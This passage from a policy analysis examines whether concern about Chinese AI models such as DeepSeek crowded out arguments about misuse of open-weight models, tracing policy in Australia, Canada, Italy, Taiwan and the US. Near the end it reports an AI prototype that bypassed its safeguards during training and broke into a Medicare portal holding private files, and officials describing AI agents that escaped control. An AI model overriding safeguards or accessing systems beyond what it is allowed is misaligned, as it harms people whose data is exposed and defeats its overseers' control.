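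Early signs suggest that Beijing will allow exports of general models after a check. The draft requires developers to register certain exports in advance until the final list takes effect. On 22 October, an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, as *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. Registration at least gives Chinese officials a chance to object before publication, which no foreign government has.

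China's draft rule would not stop a civil servant abroad from using a Chinese chatbot. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers restricted models deployed overseas but not access through APIs. The commerce ministry also leaves apps and websites unrestricted. Washington took the opposite view in June, when it treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. The Czech warning also differs from China's draft, because it restricts hosted services but permits models that are run locally. A ministry in Prague that wanted to keep its data at home by running the newest Chinese model locally might therefore find that only the chatbot was available.

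### The two cases side by side

| Rule | Gang with downloaded weights | Civil servant using the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Government-device ban | No effect | Works on official devices, not on a private phone |
| Procurement ban | No effect | Also covers DeepSeek inside other products, if agencies can find it |
| National ban on use | Almost no effect on a gang abroad; may hinder defenders | Covers private phones, but is hard to enforce |
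| Duties on developers | Can help before publication, if the developer obeys | Safety tests don't help; privacy law helps a little |
| Limits on hosting sites | A short delay, unless the site checks models first | App stores can turn away new users; the website remains |
| Export controls at source | Could stop publication; useless afterwards | No effect under China's draft |

The rules that protect the budget apply in Australia, where the civil servant is, while those that might protect the hospital apply to Z.ai before 28 August. A government can adopt both without contradiction, but it can't expect to turn a device ban into a control on misuse by adding more companies to the list.

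### How the concerns met in Washington

American politicians began to combine the two concerns in 2026. *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the earlier report by the House Select Committee on China, had these main findings: DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China, slanted its answers to suit the Communist Party, probably copied American models, and seemed to rely on restricted Nvidia chips. None of them concerned criminals who might use the model.

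In April 2026 the chairmen of that committee and the homeland security committee opened a joint investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models, including open-weight models and those accessed through APIs. The chairmen were also concerned that Chinese companies were extracting abilities from American models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). They first sent letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

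Kimi K3 broadened the debate over restrictions in July. A restriction could now be meant to keep Chinese models out of American companies, punish Moonshot for allegedly copying American models, or slow the spread of hacking tools, and supporters of one aim did not necessarily support the others. The administration threatened sanctions over the alleged copying, while its adviser David Sacks defended open models. Sanctions might persuade a company that hopes to sell in America to hold back a release. They are less likely to influence a company that has already lost American suppliers; Z.ai published GLM-5.3 while on the Entity List. On 31 July, Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar announced that they were continuing their inquiry, which by then was specifically about open-weight models built into American products and systems with sensitive data (House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen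 Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026)).

Their report of 20 November combines the two objections. Its fifth finding is that the risks grow "as PRC models become more capable", and its foreword warns that Chinese developers are giving away powerful hacking abilities with safeguards that anyone can remove. An opponent of open release could make the same argument. The chairmen use the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview to argue that nobody can still rely on Chinese models staying safely six months behind. CAISI's combined estimate put GLM-5.3 about four months behind, which supports their argument but still leaves a lag.

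The recommendations fit the concern about origin much better. The report calls for an American alternative, better tracking of which models companies run, more sharing of threat information, and penalties for copying American models. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Sharing threat information could help a hospital in Brisbane as well as one in Boston. The American alternative is harder to reconcile with the foreword. The chairmen want open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance, and if those models were also as good at hacking, the gang could download them instead.

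The US government could require American developers to test a model and remove dangerous skills before publishing it, which it cannot require of Z.ai. Open American models might also draw users and money away from Chinese developers. But they would help prevent misuse only if the government imposed such requirements, and Z.ai's weights would still be available to anyone who preferred them.

### What a middle power can do alone

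Australia has no authority over Z.ai, Hugging Face or a gang abroad. It could copy the EU's duties on developers, but a company might sooner give up the Australian market than change a model for it. Italy and Czechia are better placed because they belong to the EU, and a developer has much more to lose there. Canada and Taiwan are closer to Australia's position. (Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, which gives it some influence over who can train large models, but none over a file that is already public.)

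A middle power can still use the time before a model's weights are released. Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 for two weeks before releasing the weights, and Britain helped to test Kimi K3 before its weights came out. In that time, an Australian laboratory could test a new model through its API and warn hospitals about the kinds of flaws the model can exploit. To test a DeepSeek model, a government laboratory would need an exemption from Australia's ban, which allows exemptions for national security work. The test questions would also go to China, so the laboratory should use only flaws that are already public.

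Two weeks is too short to repair a hospital's network, but open models lag behind the best closed ones, which gives Australian defenders several more months before an open model matches them. In that time, defenders could use a closed American model to find and fix their weaknesses. The June directive showed the risk of relying on a closed American model, so a government that does so also needs a good open model as a backup.

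Australia can also require its own cloud companies to check customers who rent enough chips to run a very large model. The gang would probably rent in another country, so the check would be much more effective if other governments required it too. Australia can also talk to China, which now says it worries about the same kind of attack on its own infrastructure. China is unlikely to withhold a profitable model for Australia's sake, but it might if Chinese hospitals were just as exposed.

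## Whether the focus on China displaced arguments about misuse

The governments that restricted DeepSeek in early 2025 wrote at length about Chinese servers and Chinese law, and hardly at all about people using open models to harm others. The bans alone can't show whether concern about China displaced concern about misuse, because an order about government phones would probably leave out misuse even if that were the minister's only concern. Better evidence comes from what the same governments did about misuse before and after R1 appeared.

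### What crowding out would look like

The focus on China displaced arguments about misuse in public policy only if governments took misuse seriously before January 2025 and less seriously afterwards, and this focus caused the change.

Suppose an official in Canberra spends December 2024 drafting a rule that would make developers test open models for hacking skills before publishing them, and DeepSeek then releases R1. If worry about China displaced worry about misuse, her draft stalls and her colleagues move to work on Chinese apps. If the two worries were independent, another department bans DeepSeek's app, and the ban doesn't affect whether her draft goes ahead. If they reinforced each other, her minister tells her to hurry because DeepSeek has made people nervous about AI.

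The three hypotheses also make different predictions about what happens later. Under displacement, interest in misuse stays low for as long as governments worry about China. Under independence, the two concerns have no particular relation. Under reinforcement, they rise together.

Whether the focus on China displaced arguments about misuse also depends on which argument is meant. Many governments worry that criminals will use AI, but far fewer object to developers publishing weights. A government can easily act on the first concern without sharing the second, for example by punishing people who make deepfakes while encouraging open models.

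### What the four governments had done before R1

In November 2023 Australia, Canada and Italy signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. It warned of serious risks from "potential intentional misuse" of the most capable models, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. China signed it too, so it was then formally a partner in the effort against misuse. Taiwan did not sign. The declaration did not discuss whether developers should publish weights.

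**Australia** then began to plan binding rules for developers. In September 2024, four months before R1, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published its *Proposals Paper for Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-Risk Settings*. The paper warned that AI makes cyberattacks easier for people with little skill, and mentioned weaponisation as a possible route to catastrophic harm. It proposed ten duties, or "guardrails", for high-risk uses of AI and for every general-purpose model. It included all general-purpose models on the grounds that nobody can foresee every way people will use or misuse them, and that by the time a danger becomes foreseeable it may be too late to prevent it. Developers would have to test these models for dangerous abilities, partly by attacking them, and tell the government if they were training a very large model that might develop such abilities.

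The paper was much more tentative about open models. It noted that a developer keeps control of a model offered through an API, while a company that downloads an open model can adapt it. It asked what obligations the developer and the company should each have, and how to define "open source" so that developers couldn't use the label to escape regulation. The passage treated open release as a problem of dividing responsibility and left out the main arguments against it, which are that a released model can't be recalled and its safeguards can be removed.

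One Australian rule did treat open release as a misuse problem, but only for the worst illegal material, such as child sexual exploitation and terrorist content. In June 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, registered an industry standard that puts specific duties on platforms that distribute open-source models. The standard was due to take effect in December 2024, a month before R1 came out.

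In November 2024 an Australian Senate committee on AI also recommended a dedicated law for high-risk uses that would explicitly cover general-purpose models. The guardrails paper had drawn 275 published submissions by mid-October, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024).

Canada had gone further, introducing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in Parliament in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. Amendments proposed in November 2023 would have imposed duties on all general-purpose models, including tests of whether measures to reduce harm worked. But the government had explained in a March 2023 guide to the bill that distributing an open-source model would not by itself trigger the duties on people who make AI systems available. The original Canadian plan had therefore largely declined to adopt the argument against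 open release nearly two years before R1.

DeepSeek's release of R1 on 20 January 2025 can't have caused the failure of Canada's most ambitious attempt to regulate AI developers, because the bill had died two weeks earlier. A committee was still reviewing it clause by clause, as Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform* (2025) describes, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session on 6 January. Two days later, DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) reported that all unfinished bills had died. Attard-Frost's *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (2025), also published before R1 came out, placed the bill's failure in the context of a "historic bout of political turbulence".

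DeepSeek might still have kept the bill from coming back, but a change in the government's priorities is a simpler explanation. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said the government would put less emphasis on regulating AI and more on its economic benefits. The law firm Gowling WLG reported that the government meant to reintroduce privacy reform. The government had been trying to rewrite its privacy law since well before anyone there had heard of DeepSeek, so this plan is weak evidence of displacement, even though privacy was also the official objection to the company.

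Italy was keener to punish people who misuse AI than to impose strict rules on developers. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, Italy joined France and Germany in proposing that the makers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. The EU adopted binding duties anyway. In April 2024 the Italian cabinet approved a bill to criminalize spreading harmful deepfakes. Parliament passed the law in September 2025, nearly eight months after the Garante's order against DeepSeek, so the order evidently didn't make Italian legislators lose interest in misuse.

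Taiwan was worrying about Chinese influence on AI models long before R1. In October 2023 Academia Sinica, the national research academy, withdrew an open model built on Meta's Llama after users found that it repeated Beijing's version of basic facts, such as the date of the national day. Taiwan responded the following year by releasing a better open model, TAIDE, also built on Llama. The government published a draft of a general AI law in July 2024, and the legislature passed it in December 2025, after the DeepSeek restrictions.

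All four governments had shown some concern about harmful uses of AI before January 2025, but the objection to publishing weights had very little influence in any of them. DeepSeek could therefore hardly have displaced that objection.

An earlier American release supports this reading. In July 2024 Meta published Llama 3.1, whose largest version was then among the most capable open models. Chinese law was not a concern, so Australian officials had a good occasion to object to open release itself, if they were inclined to. The guardrails paper came out less than two months later and contained only a few lines on open models.

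### What people said in early 2025

Anyone who wanted to raise misuse that winter had plenty of material. The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, the day before Italy issued its order against DeepSeek and less than two weeks before governments were due to discuss the report's subject at a summit in Paris.

Commentators on the bans mostly talked about data. On 6 February the University of Sydney's *Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices* (2025) collected the reactions of five academics, none of whom objected to DeepSeek publishing the model. Jonathan Kummerfeld called the ban prudent because users can't control what happens to the data they give the chatbot, but he thought Australia could use DeepSeek's discoveries to build its own systems. Kai Riemer said that government data should not sit offshore in China "or any other country", and Uri Gal also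 stressed foreign access to data. Suranga Seneviratne came closest to discussing open weights. He pointed out that anyone can host a copy, which makes a complete ban hard to enforce, and added that the risk in this case might be low.

In *DeepSeek ban puts Australia at tech crossroads*, Birt, another Australian academic, called the gathering and storage of user data "the main issue" in the debate. Birt asked whether safeguards for all new tools would be better than bans on particular ones, but urged policymakers to treat DeepSeek as an opportunity.

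This is consistent with displacement, but academics asked about an order to remove an app from public servants' phones would naturally talk about public servants' data anyway. The sample is also small, with only six academics from two universities.

A researcher could test for displacement with a content analysis of the 275 submissions on the 2024 guardrails and the submissions to the 2026 parliamentary inquiry on AI. The analysis would count how many of the organisations that wrote to both treated published weights as a misuse problem each time. A researcher could also compare newspaper coverage of Llama 3.1 and R1 in this way. If organisations raised the problem in 2024 and dropped it after R1 while talking more about China, that would be good evidence of displacement.

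Ed Husic, the Australian industry minister who launched the guardrails proposal, was also one of the first Western ministers to urge caution about DeepSeek. He did so in late January 2025, because of questions about data and privacy. He lost his ministry after the May election in a Labor Party factional struggle, and by August, as a backbencher, he was calling for a dedicated AI law. His concern about DeepSeek's handling of data evidently hadn't put him off regulating developers. His departure may well have hurt the guardrails, but it had nothing to do with China.

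### When the two concerns helped each other

Some writers used DeepSeek's origin to draw attention to misuse. The three CSIS researchers who wanted Washington to ban the app also repeated a claim that criminals were 11 times more likely to exploit DeepSeek than other models. They cited the security firm Check Point as saying that criminal networks were using DeepSeek to write software that steals passwords and payment data. They also made a recommendation unrelated to China, that the US government keep assessing the cybersecurity dangers of each AI model.

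They also explained how the misuse argument could help governments whose real worry was Beijing. In their view, many of America's allies privately saw the app's risks but were afraid to offend China. DeepSeek's lack of safeguards gave these governments "an opening" to prohibit every model that neglected safety, whoever made it. In judging safety, they could then count it against an app if its home country could make the developer cooperate without legal process. Such a rule would look neutral but affect mainly Chinese products.

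The arguments about China and misuse reinforce each other here, but the focus on China distorts the argument about misuse. The CSIS researchers attributed DeepSeek's missing safeguards to the Chinese Communist Party's hurry to compete, and contrasted this with the care taken by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which limit access through APIs. They did not mention Meta, an American company whose main models anyone could download. Google had also published a family of open models, called Gemma. A reader could conclude that removable safeguards are a problem only with Chinese models, and that an American open model would be safe.

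In *Why DeepSeek Is So Dangerous*, Weber (2025) worried about a different kind of harmful user, the Chinese state. Weber expected models like DeepSeek to make surveillance cheaper and to let the authorities automate parts of policing, such as calling activists after a protest to warn them off the next one. China could then export the systems to other countries. The argument is about what a capable model lets people do, and it would apply equally to Llama, which the Chinese police can download as easily as anyone else. But because Weber presents it as an argument about DeepSeek, readers are drawn back to the model's nationality.

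Weber also complained that wide coverage of the financial, technological and national-security sides of DeepSeek had crowded out discussion of what it meant for authoritarian rule. According to the article, hardly anyone had discussed this by March 2025. But data security may have dominated the headlines for a few weeks without changing what any government did about other dangers.

In Taiwan, the focus on China probably reinforced concern about misuse and led to useful testing. The National Institute of Cyber Security ran its jailbreak tests on DeepSeek's downloadable model within weeks of the model's release, and seems unlikely to have moved so fast for an American one. But Taiwan did not change its policy on open release.

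### Other reasons why misuse lost ground

Australia is the best test of displacement because its government did retreat. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, dropped the mandatory guardrails. The plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe* by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, relies instead on existing laws and regulators, supported by a new AI Safety Institute. Ayres and Charlton, the two responsible ministers, had announced the previous month in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* that the institute would evaluate what new models can do.

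The chapter doesn't name China, as it would be expected to if concern about China had replaced the guardrails. It doesn't mention open models either, although OpenAI had published the weights of gpt-oss only four months earlier. It does cover misuse: the government promises action against crime committed with AI, counts the enforceable codes under the online safety law among the country's protections, and says it will regulate further if it needs to deal with "bad actors". So the government still acknowledged the danger but no longer planned to impose special duties on developers.

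#### Legal powers

The simplest explanation for why the bans don't mention misuse is that the agencies that issued them had no power over it. Stephanie Foster, the secretary of Home Affairs, could decide what government bodies ran on their computers but had no authority over what DeepSeek published. The industry department was responsible for the guardrails.

This explains the wording of the bans well, but Home Affairs dealt with more than foreign apps, since it was also the lead department for AI and national security. According to the plan, it coordinated a group of agencies on synthetic biology and AI, which would cover the worry about engineered pathogens. The plan mentions this group in the same short passage as the protective security rules under which Foster had banned DeepSeek. So ten months after the ban, one department was working on both concerns, using security rules for one and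 a group of agencies for the other.

#### The turn to growth

The international mood changed in the same weeks as the bans. The Bletchley meeting had been called the AI Safety Summit, but France named its successor, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, the AI Action Summit and used it to announce large investments. About 60 signatories, including Australia, Canada, Italy and China, endorsed a closing statement that listed making AI "open" as a priority. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

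JD Vance, the American vice president, told the summit that he had come to discuss opportunity and was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety". In the same speech he warned other countries against technology from authoritarian governments. The speech is perhaps the clearest example of China replacing safety as the concern. But the American retreat from AI regulation was not a reaction to DeepSeek. President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety on 20 January, his first day in office and the day R1 came out, and his party had promised to do so the summer before. France had also chosen the summit's name in 2024, before R1 came out.

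Australia's reasons for dropping the guardrails were mostly economic as well. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, recommended pausing them until the government had checked existing laws for gaps. Australia was also working on a technology deal with the United States, whose government disliked foreign regulation of American AI companies. That may have made ministers more cautious about regulating AI, though how much is hard to tell.

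R1 probably did contribute to the turn to growth through its low price. A cheap, capable model from outside the United States encouraged other countries to think they could compete too. This would have weakened support for strict rules on developers even if nobody had feared Beijing. The cause would then be enthusiasm for open models rather than security fears.

#### Hopes for national industries

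Countries that can't train leading models have a reason to favor open ones. Taiwan had built TAIDE on Meta's weights, and Italy had worked with France, which was protecting its own company, Mistral, to resist strict rules on developers. These preferences go back to 2023 and 2024, so they can explain why the objection to open release never gained much support in Taiwan or Italy.

They explain Australia less well, because its government put more effort into attracting American companies that keep their weights private. *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese in July 2026, supports both building AI "right here" and attracting the leading developers. That gave the government a motive to treat OpenAI and Anthropic leniently, but no particular reason to protect DeepSeek or Z.ai from an objection to open weights.

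#### Doubt about the danger

Officials may also have doubted that open models added much risk. That view was reasonable in early 2025, and the laboratory trial with novices later gave it some support.

If doubt was the reason, concern should have grown with the evidence, and Australian policy did become stricter in 2026, the year of Mythos Preview and Kimi K3. But not all ministers thought they should wait for proof. In a speech that was online by early July, Andrew Charlton, by then the assistant minister for technology, argued that governments must respond to frontier risks before the evidence is undeniable, when it may be too late. This was also the reasoning in the 2024 guardrails paper, which his government had shelved seven months earlier.

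Charlton also said that good policy keeps both near-term harms and frontier risks in view "without letting either one crowd out the other". He was referring to competition between consumer protection and the dangers of future models.

### Australia returns to binding rules

On 15 July 2026 Albanese announced that Australia would legislate national standards for AI. The law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) called this a significant shift, since the government had previously relied on voluntary codes and existing laws. A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department would draft the standards, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that, as part of the plan, the government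 promised to respond to the misuse of AI by "extremists and bad actors".

A commentary from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, criticised the new standards as softer than the abandoned guardrails and in line with an international preference for light rules.

Albanese also warned against handing Australia's security to "foreign monopolies". He spoke a month after Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its best models, so he probably had American companies in mind at least as much as Chinese ones.

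Australia then learned that on 18 June an OpenAI model had got into a government portal for statistics from Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the model as a prototype that bypassed its safeguards during training and broke into a section that held private files. OpenAI didn't tell the government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Ministers had announced the July plan before they knew about the breach, so the breach can't have caused their change of direction, although it surely made them more determined.

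It also changed what officials said in parliament. Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026) reports that Abigail Bradshaw, who runs the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyberintelligence agency, complained to the parliamentary inquiry into AI on 18 September that her agency was learning about AI agents that had escaped control mainly from the media and voluntary conversations. She wanted American companies to train their models in Australia, and suggested that the government could require early access to the models for testing. At the same hearing, Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the prime minister's department, said that police could talk to the companies more easily if they were in the country, so that misuse of their platforms didn't threaten Australian lives.

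Gifford's remark shows how far the Australian discussion of misuse was from the objection to open release. He was worried about chatbots run by companies that the police can contact. When a gang runs a copy of GLM-5.3 on its own server, the police have no such company to contact.

Chris Crozier, the chief AI officer at the Department of Defence, warned that information could leak from AI that runs abroad. This concern had dominated the case against DeepSeek, but Crozier applied it to offshore systems in general. He added that Defence couldn't depend on a technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off".

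On 10 November Albanese announced a regulator to enforce the standards. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies will have to let independent evaluators test their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider criminal penalties for the worst violations. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the rules will cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, so they will apply based on how capable a company's models are, regardless of its nationality.

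These events are hard to reconcile with displacement, because strict rules for developers returned while suspicion of Chinese products was as strong as ever. The DeepSeek ban was still in force, Foster had added a wider list of forbidden products in October 2025, and in the month of Albanese's announcement Australians were arguing about whether the supposedly sovereign Agentaus 1 was a Chinese model in disguise. If fear of China had been holding back rules on dangerous capabilities, that fear should have eased before the rules returned.

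The Australian record best fits the view that the focus on China and the arguments about misuse were independent, since policy changed twice without requiring concern about DeepSeek to ease. Australia dropped the guardrails in 2025 for economic and political reasons. Similar duties returned in 2026 because the models had become more capable and the government was unhappy about depending on foreign companies.

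The Medicare breach is weaker evidence about misuse, because the model broke into the portal by itself, against its developer's wishes. The government's response shows that suspicion of China did not stop Australia from regulating what AI can do. But the government might not have reacted as strongly to a criminal using a downloaded model, especially if nobody could tell which model it was.

The focus on China may still have displaced some discussion of open release. In February 2025 DeepSeek's open-weight model was in the news every day, which gave officials an unusually good opportunity to explain that openly released weights cannot be recalled. The Australian government used that attention to talk about data and foreign control. Some of the public interest in DeepSeek might otherwise have gone to the release of its weights. But Australian officials also said little about open release when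 American developers released Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss, which suggests that most of that interest would not have shifted to the subject.

The new Australian rules may force the government to take a position on open models. Z.ai can't keep security controls on other people's copies of GLM-5.3, so a strict reading of the duty would make it very hard to comply while publishing a frontier model's weights. Developers have two easy ways to avoid the duty. Government documents define frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge, which might exclude open models that trail the best closed ones by four months. And a company that only uploads a file to an American website may not count as operating in Australia. The government asked in its 2024 guardrails paper what obligations the developers of open models should have, and the legislation will have to specify those obligations or leave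 these developers out.
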